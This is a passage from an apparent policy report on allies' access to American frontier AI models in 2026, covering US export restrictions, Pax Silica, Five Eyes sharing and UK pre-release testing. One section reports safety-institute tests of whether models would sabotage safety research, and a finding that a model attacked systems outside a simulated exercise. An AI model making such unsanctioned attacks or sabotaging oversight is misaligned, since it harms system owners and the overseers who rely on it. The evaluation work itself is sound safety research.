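### How allies responded

The British government spent several days asking for an exemption from the American restrictions. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, citing the Telegraph, quoted a source who saw "zero chance" of special treatment for Britain. American officials indicated that if they eased the restrictions, they would probably do so for every country at once.

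Britain had as much reason as any country to expect an exemption, because it is in NATO, the Five Eyes and AUKUS, and its own institute had tested Fable 5's safeguards. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said the world's most advanced AI had been "cut off for everyone in Britain". He and the business secretary, Peter Kyle, used the episode to argue for developing more AI at home.

The EU had even less time with Mythos. Anthropic offered it access in early June, after weeks of negotiations, and the order took that access away days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The order also shut out cybersecurity defenders in allied countries. Dozens of cybersecurity experts, including staff from Nvidia and Mercedes-Benz, signed an open letter arguing that this would make Western networks less secure.

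The order came three days before leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met in Evian, France. During the opening dinner, several delegations talked with American officials, mainly Lutnick, about a possible exemption for "trusted partners", according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). A trusted partner would be a country or organisation approved to use restricted American models.

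One of Reuters' sources said the partners could be either countries or companies. If Washington approved whole countries, allied governments could decide which of their banks and hospitals needed the models most, but if it approved companies, American officials would make that choice and an alliance might not help at all.

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, appealed to American self-interest. According to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, she said that Europe and the United States use each other's technology and have connected financial systems. An attack on a European bank could therefore hurt American ones, which gave Washington a reason to help Europe defend itself.

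The summit produced no agreement on access. Leaders did agree to share data and develop common standards for assessing AI models, according to *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026). French President Emmanuel Macron said he expected progress on wider access within weeks.

### Lifting the order

On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. All of them were American organisations, mostly chosen because they run or protect critical infrastructure. The letter also exempted the foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic. A British engineer could therefore use Mythos 5 at an approved American power company but not at a power company in Britain. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place.

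On 30 June, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models for every country, much as American officials had told the British they would. Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Anthropic said it was working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to more organisations, including some outside the United States.

### A policy towards allies or a quarrel with Anthropic?

The Trump administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use of its models. In February 2026, the Defense Department labelled the company a "supply chain risk". The department had never applied that label to an American company, and Anthropic challenged the label in court. Just Security notes that the June order led to speculation that the government was singling out the company again.

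On 26 June, the same day that Lutnick partly relaxed the order on Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of trusted partners, at the government's request. It had shown the government the models beforehand and shared the partners' names. OpenAI described the limits as a short-term step towards a wider release in the following weeks.

For a few days, both companies' newest and most powerful models were available only to groups that the government knew about or had approved. This suggests the administration wanted to control early access to such models, whoever made them. Its quarrel with Anthropic may explain why it gave Anthropic a legal order but made a request to OpenAI. But Anthropic had also refused to pause its release, while OpenAI cooperated before launch. OpenAI may have been more willing to agree because it had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier.

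None of this amounts to a policy towards allies. City AM reported that the administration originally aimed to make Anthropic withdraw the models completely and was not targeting Britain or Europe. An executive order of 2 June had asked developers to submit models for government testing before release, but it was voluntary and deliberately avoided a licensing system. The administration therefore had no obvious power to stop Americans from using a model. It could use export law to restrict foreigners, however, and in practice that was enough to make Anthropic withdraw the models.

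This explanation is less reassuring for allies than it sounds. In June 2026, Britain had nothing it could offer in the short term to keep its access, and there is no public sign that Washington asked for anything. The United States gained no obvious concessions and gave its allies a reason to doubt that their access to American AI would last.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, argues that such restrictions may lead more countries to choose open-weight models, which they can download and run on their own computers. No foreign government can switch these models off remotely. Many of the most popular ones are Chinese, so an order intended to protect American security could help Chinese developers win customers. The paper gives the example of Singapore, whose national AI programme builds on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

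### What became of the trusted partners

The idea of trusted partners lasted through the summer, but mainly as a way for the American government to approve companies. In July, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme for sharing information about software flaws. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026) reported that, according to CNBC's sources, the programme would also let the White House decide which companies could use new frontier models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen their own partners. The White House denied that it approved releases and said that participation was voluntary. After what had happened in June, developers had good reason to doubt how voluntary it was.

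David Sacks, formerly the White House's main AI adviser, criticised the approach, arguing that other countries would not follow American rules. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had just released Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent test. If foreigners can get similar capabilities from China, restricting American models protects the United States less and drives away more customers.

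The rules for joining remained unclear. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the government's framework for reviewing frontier models was secret, although some large developers had read it. Groups from both the left and the right wanted the White House to publish it. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described strong demand among companies for trusted-partner status, which would let them use the most advanced models before the public.

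By early December 2026, neither Washington nor the G7 appears to have announced a trusted-partner scheme for allied governments. The administration was still working mainly with American companies, and its AI task force met with six that had signed an AI accord, including Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Allies' access still depended on decisions that Washington could reverse quickly. The administration had asked American developers to stop even British testing of unreleased models, and that testing resumed only after Washington changed its mind again in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

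## What have the members of Pax Silica agreed to do?

The State Department was recruiting governments as "trusted partners" in Pax Silica while the White House was deciding which companies could use frontier models. The coalition aims to secure the whole AI supply chain, from mines to data centres. In its first year, members signed three joint declarations. These are political, so a government that ignores them breaks no law and faces no set penalty.

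| Text | Signatories | What they say they will do |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration (December 2025) | 7 at first, 25 by August 2026 | Depend less on unreliable suppliers, tighten investment security and try to share AI technology with trusted partners |
| Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership (June 2026) | 35 | Favour rules that encourage innovation, cooperate on research and explore joint exports of AI systems |
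| San Francisco Declaration (November 2026) | 10 at first | Protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, partly through five working groups |

### The founding declaration

The signatories of the *Pax Silica Declaration* want to rely less on a few dominant suppliers and more on each other. They intend to counter overcapacity and dumping (selling abroad at unfairly low prices) and hope to build trusted cables and data centres. The text does not mention China, although Western governments often make these complaints about Chinese industry.

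The wording leaves each government free to do very little, because signatories only "encourage", "seek" and "intend". Their most concrete offer, which covers the full range of AI technology, is to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners". Britain was a founding signatory, but the American order of June 2026 still cut it off from Anthropic's best models. The signatories say only that they understand the importance of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies" on export controls, so each keeps its own rules. The text creates no secretariat, budget or common control list.

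Counts of the founders vary, partly because some include governments that only attended. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (Kertai, 2026) lists seven signatories: the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026) names the same seven. BowerGroupAsia's *US Inaugurates Pax Silica With Seven Allies* omits Israel from the signatories, listing it with the Netherlands and the UAE as having attended without signing. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) counts eleven. Canada, Taiwan, the European Union and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, were observers.

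Qatar and the UAE joined early in 2026. India followed in February, on the last day of an AI summit it was hosting, according to Bhandari (2026). According to Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition*, nine countries and the EU also signed at a second Pax Silica summit, held in Washington in June: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama.

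### The June statement and American AI exports

Jacob Helberg, the US official who leads Pax Silica, presented the second text at the June summit as a "Declaration on AI Opportunity", but its official title is the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. Thirty-five countries and regions signed it, according to *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

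A country can sign this statement without being a member of Pax Silica, as Bahrain did, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). The same article says that Pax Silica has 35 members, but this confuses the list of members with the list of signatories.

The signatories support "pro-growth" regulation, joint research on energy and minerals, and easier cross-border investment in AI companies. On 25 June, Helberg said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to IANS' *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026). His own government was still restricting foreigners' use of Anthropic's models at the time.

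The signatories also plan to explore jointly exporting their "AI stack", the full set of technology needed to run AI. In July 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme for selling American stacks abroad. Under this programme, groups of companies propose packages that combine chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications, and federal agencies can help finance the sale.

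The export programme has a strategic purpose as well as a commercial one. A government that buys a whole package will find it harder to switch suppliers later than one that buys only chips. If many countries build their public services on American packages, fewer will build them on Chinese ones, and Washington will gain more of the power over hubs that Farrell and Newman describe. Joint exports could make the programme more attractive to allies by giving their firms a share of the sales. The June statement does not specify what that share would be.

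### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, the United States and nine partners signed a third text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The partners were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), they agreed to protect two kinds of assets:

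- **Sensitive technologies** are goods, software, materials, knowledge and manufacturing abilities that could give a hostile actor a military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage.
- **Critical infrastructure** includes ports, transport, communications, energy networks and the digital platforms that coordinate them.

These categories could cover much of a modern economy, and they are far less precise than the thresholds in the Dutch and Japanese export rules. In language similar to that of a defence pact, the signatories affirm that "the security of each participant is strengthened by the vigilance of all". They promise vigilance over technology and infrastructure but do not promise to defend one another.

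The signatories proposed five working groups. One would develop policies that favour innovation, and another would promote the use of AI in important industries. A third would coordinate the supply chain, and a fourth would work on "safe harbours" and secure supply-chain hubs. The fifth would work on the security and resilience of AI. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions.

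Fewer governments have signed the November declaration on protecting technology than the June statement on promoting it. This fits Olson and Zeckhauser's theory of free riding, but the gap may partly reflect timing. The June statement came out of a large summit and the November declaration out of a small retreat for founders, and Open Magazine reported that Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission would probably sign the declaration a week later.

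### Money and the Panama project

Pax Silica has little public money behind it so far. In March 2026, the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip infrastructure. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) could not establish how much of that money Congress had approved or the department had spent. Even the full amount would be small for this industry. SK Hynix was considering an investment in New York 180 times as large.

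The department hopes that private investors and sovereign wealth funds will add to the $250 million. Gulf members could make a large difference. MGX, an Abu Dhabi AI investment company, attended the June summit.

The most detailed project so far is a system for checking cargo, starting in Panama. Helberg introduced it in June as Pax Pass, and the State Department later invited bids for what appears to be the same project under the name Silicon Highway. The system would work roughly as follows:

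1. It collects a shipment's cargo manifest, customs declaration and shipping records, and uses cryptography to verify the shipment.
2. AI software looks for discrepancies between the records and estimates the risk that something is wrong.
3. Approved shippers with low-risk cargo get faster processing, which leaves inspectors more time for the rest.

Customs officers would still make the legal decisions. The system could help them catch false paperwork like that used in the Toshiba affair. It would help less with direct shipments of chips between two Asian countries, such as the suspected shipments from Malaysia to China, unless those countries adopted it too.

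The State Department offered up to $50 million for the Panama pilot and a possible expansion to other countries. It announced the competition on 12 August and closed it eight days later. The public notice listed the programme's total funding as $0, which may be a clerical error. By 17 November, Bureaucracy Times had been unable to confirm that anyone had won the contract or started work.

Pax Silica also has a training programme, Foundry School, which the State Department is setting up with Stanford University to teach advanced manufacturing. Helberg wants to keep the organisation small, calling Pax Silica "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy". Being small lets the coalition start projects quickly, but also makes it depend heavily on one part of the State Department, and it could fade if a later administration lost interest.

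### Partners without defence treaties

Only four of the nine partners that signed in San Francisco have a mutual-defence treaty with the United States: Australia, Britain, Japan and South Korea. India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the UAE do not, although the United States promised to protect Qatar in a 2025 executive order. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have limited the advanced chips those five could import. Canada and Taiwan, which were in the rule's least restricted group, have not joined Pax Silica.

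The State Department seems to care more about what a country can contribute than whether it is an ally. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* describes a division of labour in which the Gulf states bring energy and capital, Israel brings chip design, and Australia and the Nordic countries bring minerals. Panama has its canal. Kazakhstan has minerals, but it also has a defence treaty with Russia, so membership does not require military alignment with the United States.

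Taiwan is not a member, most likely because the United States and most other members do not recognise it as a state. A lack of capability cannot be the reason, since Taiwan is home to the chipmaker TSMC. Taiwan took part in the June summit without signing, as 何 reported, and the State Department praised its role in AI manufacturing. At that summit, a senior American diplomat said that advanced chips must stay in the hands of trusted partners, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026).

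Canada's absence is harder to explain, because Canada is a NATO and Five Eyes member with large mineral reserves. Its trade quarrel with the Trump administration may be part of the reason. ORF America's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* called the original choice of partners "a bit haphazard" and criticised the omission of Canada, Taiwan, India and the EU. India and the EU have since joined.

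Choosing partners this way changes the bargaining. In the export control game, Washington could penalise an ally by making its protection less certain. India has no American promise of protection to lose, so Washington has to offer it chips, investment or market access instead. India can also cooperate on minerals or chips with less fear of being drawn into an American war, because it has not agreed to join one.

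### The argument for a loose coalition

Supporters of Pax Silica point out that no country controls the whole AI supply chain. Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau said in June that the members have combined abilities that "no command economy can match alone". A loose coalition can include India, which avoids formal alliances, and the Gulf states, which trade heavily with China. A binding treaty would probably have kept some of them out, for the same reason Lind and Mastanduno give against a formal new CoCom.

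Critics reply that the obligations are too weak to matter. CoCom had no treaty either, but it had common lists of restricted goods and a veto over sales, and Pax Silica's founding text provides for neither. The San Francisco working groups could eventually draw up common lists, but the members would first have to agree on how dangerous China is, and they have not managed to agree on that when dealing with chipmaking machines.

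The gains may also be unequal. *Pax Silica*, from the Spanish think tank Real Instituto Elcano, argues that the lack of a coherent chip policy weakens Europe's bargaining power, even though ASML controls an essential stage of production. A later paper, ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, finds few tangible results so far and argues that the coalition needs real projects to stay relevant. It describes Foundry School and the Panama pilot as small but worthwhile.

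American chip sales to China also make it harder to persuade partners to give anything up. The Trump administration announced the H200 sales the same week it launched Pax Silica, and ORF America argued that the sales did not match the stakes American officials described at the launch.

### Competition from China

Pax Silica members can still use Chinese AI. Singapore, a founding signatory, uses it in its national AI programme. Neither the founding declaration nor the June statement forbids this, and the June statement supports "trusted" open models without defining "trusted". Since Chinese open-weight models are free and the best of them are competitive, an American package has to offer something more, such as better chips or dependable service. The shutdown of June 2026 made it harder to claim that American service is dependable.

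China is weaker in hardware, so partner countries may run Chinese models on American chips. The United States could still restrict their supply of new chips, but it could not withdraw the models.

The Chinese government presents Pax Silica as an attempt to exclude China. On 16 November, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that AI belongs to all humanity and that countries should not form closed groups along ideological lines, according to 金融界's *美国等10国签署《持久繁荣安全基础旧金山宣言》，美方试图借此减少对华供应链依赖* (2026). *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accuses the signatories of "blockading the AI supply chain". That is an overstatement, since the declaration stops no sales. The complaint about exclusion has more substance, because reducing dependence on China is one of the coalition's main purposes.

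Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes Beijing's plans for international AI institutions of its own. Many governments will probably take what they can from both sides, and Pax Silica's loose rules make that easy.

### Has membership changed what anyone does?

The Philippines has made the clearest change. Its government agreed to develop an industrial zone in New Clark City, about two hours from Manila, as part of Pax Silica. In June, Helberg called it the first of what he hopes will be a network of manufacturing hubs. According to *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026), the zone would cover about 3,000 football fields and could use up to 90 million litres of water a day. That would supply 450,000 people at 200 litres each a day.

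More than 70 Philippine organisations have formed a network to oppose Pax Silica, and tens of thousands of people have protested. Opponents worry that the hub will strain water and electricity supplies and displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people. People near New Clark City would face many of the local harms, while the United States and other members would share the benefits of a safer supply chain. The hub may also create jobs, but the Philippine government's decision to sign does not mean its citizens will accept the project.

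The UAE may be a second example. In February 2026, the Abu Dhabi company G42 proposed a system for Pax Silica that would continuously track where its American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. This would be stricter than periodic audits, and other members could copy it. But it is only a proposal, and G42 already had a strong reason to reassure Washington because it wants American chips. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) reported that the two governments also work on AI through a separate bilateral partnership. Pax Silica may therefore have contributed little.

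The EU moved closer to the June statement when it delayed its AI Act's rules for high-risk systems by 16 months, but the European Commission had proposed a delay in November 2025, before Pax Silica existed.

Membership seems to have changed little on export controls. The Netherlands endorsed cooperation on protecting sensitive technology when it signed the founding declaration in June 2026, but it was still opposing the MATCH Act in December.

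## Can the Five Eyes share frontier AI?

The Five Eyes (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) have stricter rules than Pax Silica and far more practice at sharing, having exchanged secret intelligence for decades. They therefore seem better placed than any other group of allies to share restricted AI models. So far, though, they have shared warnings and test results about frontier models more readily than the models themselves.

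### How intelligence sharing works

The partnership grew out of British and American codebreaking in the Second World War. On 5 March 1946, the two countries' signals intelligence boards signed a secret agreement, later known as the UKUSA Agreement, on intercepting and decoding foreign communications. Canada, Australia and New Zealand became full partners over the next ten years. Britain and the United States did not publish the text until 2010.

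The 1946 agreement gave each side more freedom to withhold its methods than its products. Each side promised to share the products of its work, such as intercepted messages and translations, unless both agreed to an exception. Each also promised to share its methods, but could decide alone to withhold one if it told the other side. A frontier model is closer to a method than a product, because an agency would use it to find new information or new ways into a computer.

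The Five Eyes members divide intelligence gathering mostly by region. By most accounts, Britain concentrates on Europe and western Russia, Australia on South-East Asia and New Zealand on the South Pacific, while the United States covers most of the world. Location gives the smaller partners something to offer, since a listening station in Australia can pick up signals that one in Maryland cannot. These partners have no similar advantage in frontier AI, where American companies make the group's most capable models.

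Under a rule called originator control, a country that supplies intelligence decides who else sees it. If a British analyst wants to show an American report to a Japanese colleague, she has to ask the American agency that produced it. The agency can agree, refuse or write a version that hides the source.

American agencies write "REL TO" and a list of countries on material that those countries may see. They write "NOFORN" on material that no foreigner may see, including a British officer working in an American headquarters. Allied officers have complained that NOFORN kept them from seeing reports containing their own country's intelligence.

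### From reports to models

Originator control suits reports because a government owns them and can copy them easily. A frontier model usually belongs to a company, and each request to it uses compute. An ally could receive findings about the model, permission to use it over a network, or a copy of its weights.

| | Report or test findings | Remote access to a model | Copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
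| **Who decides?** | The agency that produced them | The company, within limits set by Washington | The company, within limits set by Washington |
| **Cost of another user** | Almost nothing | Compute for every request | Enough chips to run the model |
| **Can the supplier take it back?** | No, though it can stop sending more | Yes, at once | Not reliably |
| **What can the supplier learn about the user?** | Very little | Potentially every request | Very little |

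Remote access to a model gives the supplier more control than any marking on a document, because the developer can close the account. After a quarrel, Britain could keep an American report but could lose the use of an American model. Remote access is therefore safer for Washington to grant than a report, but London takes a greater risk by depending on it.

Sharing access to a frontier model could also reveal the user's secrets to the model's operator. If a British agency asks an American model to look for flaws in a particular router, the operator may learn which router interests the agency. Running the model in a secure British data centre would avoid this, but it would put the weights in another country, where a spy might steal them.

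If a developer trains a model on shared intelligence reports from all five countries, the model may repeat a passage without its original marking, and removing one country's material afterwards is difficult. A safer design keeps the reports in a database. When someone asks a question, the software checks that person's nationality and clearance, then passes only permitted documents to the model. This preserves originator control, but the model may miss a connection between two reports if no single user is allowed to read both.

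### The statements of June and August 2026

On 22 June 2026, six officials from the Five Eyes cyber security agencies published a joint warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). Two were American, one from the National Security Agency and one from the agency that protects civilian infrastructure. The six expected frontier models to transform both cyberattack and cyberdefence, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months."

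The officials addressed the warning to business leaders, advising companies to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install security updates faster, deal with unsupported software, restrict access to important systems and rehearse their response to an attack. They acknowledged that these steps were not new, but said AI had made them urgent by shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack.

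The officials also urged organisations to defend themselves with AI, but said nothing about sharing models. The Record's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm about AI’s threat to cybersecurity* pointed out that the American order against foreign use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was then ten days old. The United States was therefore advising an Australian hospital, for example, to use AI defensively while American export law barred it from using two of the strongest models.

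According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, officials said the urgency was partly due to the rapid progress of Chinese and Japanese models. If so, restricting American models could at most give defenders more time.

The second statement came from the Five Country Ministerial (2026), a meeting of home affairs, interior and security ministers in Sydney on 25 and 26 August. The ministers promised to work more closely with industry, "including enabling timely access to frontier models", to support secure innovation and strengthen cybersecurity. They did not say who would get access, how soon, or whether access would come before a model's public release.

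Sharing frontier AI was a new subject for the group. In the communiqué of the Five Country Ministerial (2024), ministers treated AI mainly as a way for criminals and hostile states to produce harmful material, such as malware, disinformation and images of child abuse. They promised to keep exchanging information about their regulations and to shape international standards, but did not mention access to models. By 2026, having the most capable models had become part of national security.

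The ministers also discussed which characteristics of a model might require more government scrutiny, but announced no agreed criteria. If all five governments had decided, for example, to examine any model that could break into a well-defended network unaided, developers could have prepared one set of tests for all five. Without common criteria, each government decides for itself, and the American decision matters most because the United States has jurisdiction over the companies.

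More modestly, the ministers compared lessons from national tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through an imaginary AI crisis. The Five Eyes already do this kind of sharing well, because each country owns its findings and loses little by passing them on.

The promise of timely access was harder to keep, partly because the ministers in Sydney did not control that access. The United States usually sends homeland security officials to these meetings, but the Commerce Department had issued the June order and the White House was supervising new releases. On 1 September, six days after the meeting's final session began, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to American organisations only.

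### Testing American models in Britain

An AI security institute needs access to a model before release for its findings to influence that release. Britain founded the first such institute in 2023, and the United States soon set up its own. The two institutes agreed in April 2024 to work together, and later that year they tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Each institute ran its own tests on the same model, so they could divide the work and compare results.

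These arrangements depend on companies volunteering their models. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has agreements with five major developers. It added Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and had already updated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

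Britain's AI Security Institute also had early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, and tested whether pre-release versions would sabotage safety research. In a separate cyber test published in April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relayed the Financial Times' finding that Britain's institute did not receive Mythos 5.1 before its release, although comparable American organisations did. It was the first major model kept from the institute in this way. Anthropic gave no public explanation, and British officials feared that American companies were becoming more protectionist.

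Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Politico revealed the request on 24 September, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. An American official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies".

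The administration wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This makes some sense, because a model that finds software flaws is dangerous until someone repairs them, and each additional tester adds a risk of leaks. But British testers could find problems that American ones miss, and a long American review might leave them no time to test before release.

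Access after release would not have been an adequate substitute. British testers could use Fable 5.1, the public version of the same model, like any other customer. But its safeguards, described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), would block many of the requests in a serious cyber test. Testers need a version without those safeguards to find out what an attacker could do after getting around them.

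OpenAI continued to provide such versions. In response to the Mythos report, a Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that the AI Security Institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release. The institute gave the model a simulated cybersecurity exercise and observed whether it attacked systems outside the exercise. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Other AI models simulated everything GPT-6 Astra attacked, so no real systems were at risk.

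After Washington reversed its request in October, the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, a few days before the model launched. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the model broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts. Its median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

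The network followed many recommended security practices and contained no deliberately planted weakness, unlike the AI Security Institute's earlier networks. However, the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) makes clear that the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do, because the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the testers had intended. Even so, the improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol was large and supported OpenAI's decision to give both newer models its highest cyber risk rating.

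Britain has paid for much of this work. The institute spent five months building the network with a security firm, and its published results help American companies and agencies as well as British ones. Stan cites Bloomberg's description of the institute as the world's best-funded government AI body of its kind. Britain's spending fits poorly with the theory of free riding, under which smaller allies should contribute little. Britain may be an exception because it also gets private benefits, including early knowledge of American models and some influence over how developers protect them.

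The findings Britain publishes may become more important if CAISI, the American institute, publishes less. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that CAISI would keep testing models internally but might not be able to share its findings with the public.

Opinions differ on whether Britain can rely on this arrangement. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London policy organisation, argued after the Mythos report that Washington increasingly sees its lead in AI as a security asset and may come to regard British testing as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called any British strategy that depends on the AI Security Institute for more than two years "unserious". The return of access in October counts against the most pessimistic version of this argument, but it also confirms that Washington can grant and withdraw access.

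The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argued instead that governments should make independent testing mandatory. A British law could require tests before a company sold its model in Britain. But it could not easily force an American company to hand over a model that the US government wanted to keep at home, and the company might release its models in Britain later.

### When governments stop sharing

Political disputes can disrupt intelligence sharing, though usually only part of it. In the mid-1980s, New Zealand refused visits from ships that might carry nuclear weapons. The United States responded by suspending its defence obligations to New Zealand and supplying it with less intelligence. But the two countries' signals agencies continued to work together, and New Zealand stayed in the Five Eyes.

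Ukraine, which has no alliance with the United States, fared worse. On 5 March 2025, five days after Presidents Trump and Zelensky argued in front of television cameras, CIA director John Ratcliffe confirmed that Washington had paused intelligence sharing with Kyiv. Press reports said that Washington also told its allies not to pass American intelligence to Ukraine, which it could do under originator control. Sharing resumed on 11 March, when Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire.

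During the pause, the US government also suspended Ukrainian accounts on a service that provided satellite images from Maxar, an American company. This is probably the closest precedent for cutting off an AI model. Ukraine could keep the images it had already downloaded but could not order new ones. Washington made the decision, even though a private company took the pictures.

Full members of the Five Eyes have also lost access to American intelligence on particular subjects. In July 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, ordered agencies to withhold intelligence about the Russia–Ukraine peace negotiations from all foreign partners, according to CBS News, but agencies continued to share other intelligence.

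CNN reported in November 2025 that Britain had stopped giving the United States information about boats in the Caribbean suspected of carrying drugs. American forces had been attacking such boats since September, and British officials reportedly considered the strikes illegal and did not want to be complicit. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the story false, and the British government did not confirm it. If the report is right, Britain could object by withholding intelligence because it had collected some of it itself, partly from its territories in the region, but it has much less to withhold in a dispute over AI models.

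A general preference for putting American security first seems to explain the 2026 interruption to model testing better than a quarrel with Britain does. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, suggested that Britain was being punished for regulating online speech, but the American official quoted by Politico gave a different reason and said the policy applied to every new frontier model. Britain also made no public concession before Washington changed its mind. Good relations with Washington may therefore not protect an ally from another interruption.

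Intelligence sharing has been more resilient than model testing because the partners have spent decades building it into shared bases, staff exchanges and daily routines. Stopping all of it would leave American agencies without information they need. Model testing has few of these ties. An American official can interrupt it with a request to two companies, and Britain bears most of the immediate harm.

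### Would a sixth member help?

Japanese and American politicians have occasionally proposed adding Japan to the Five Eyes. Japan makes equipment that chip factories need, hosts American forces close to China and has its own AI institute. One of the old objections to its membership was that it protected secrets poorly. Japan has addressed this with a secrecy law in 2013 and a wider system of security clearances that took effect in 2025.

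Worries about leaks remain. The Washington Post reported in 2023 that Chinese military hackers had penetrated Japan's defence networks. Adding Japan as a sixth member would also complicate originator control, since the present members would have to decide which of their sources and methods Japan could see. They might respond by marking more material for release to fewer countries, in which case the larger group would share less.

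Japan can do much of the useful work without joining the Five Eyes. Its agencies joined those of the Five Eyes, Germany and South Korea in a 2024 warning about a Chinese hacking group. Its AI institute belongs to an international network that held its first joint testing exercise that year, using Meta's Llama 3.1. Anyone could download that model, so the participants did not need permission from the US government or have to share secrets. Japan also took part in the G7's discussion of trusted partners in June 2026, along with France, Germany and Italy.

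Membership would not guarantee access to restricted models either, as Britain discovered with Mythos 5.1. Some Japanese developers are already looking for other ways to get similar capabilities. The Tokyo company Sakana AI sells a system, Fugu Ultra, that sends each task to whichever publicly available model suits it. Axios reported that the company advertises it as free of export-control risk. The system can replace a model that becomes unavailable, but it relies partly on American models, so a broad American restriction would probably weaken it.

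Countries outside the Five Eyes can get some access by negotiating directly. In September 2026, the EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 after months of talks, but it did not receive Mythos 5.1. Britain got its early access to OpenAI's models through an institute whose tests the company found useful. Building up its own testing institute may therefore do more to get Japan early access than joining the Five Eyes would.

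## Can allies build military AI together?

Australia, Britain and the United States already share secret intelligence as members of the Five Eyes. Under AUKUS Pillar II, they are also trying to develop military technology together in eight advanced areas, including undersea warfare, electronic warfare, and AI and autonomy. These three countries are among the closest allies in the world, so anything that hinders their joint work will probably hinder other allies more.

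### Sending software from Adelaide to Rhode Island

Suppose a firm in Adelaide writes navigation software for undersea drones. Satellite signals barely penetrate water, so the software estimates a drone's position from its motion sensors and corrects the estimate by comparing sonar readings with a map of the seabed. A firm in Rhode Island wants to test the software in a large drone it is building for the US Navy.

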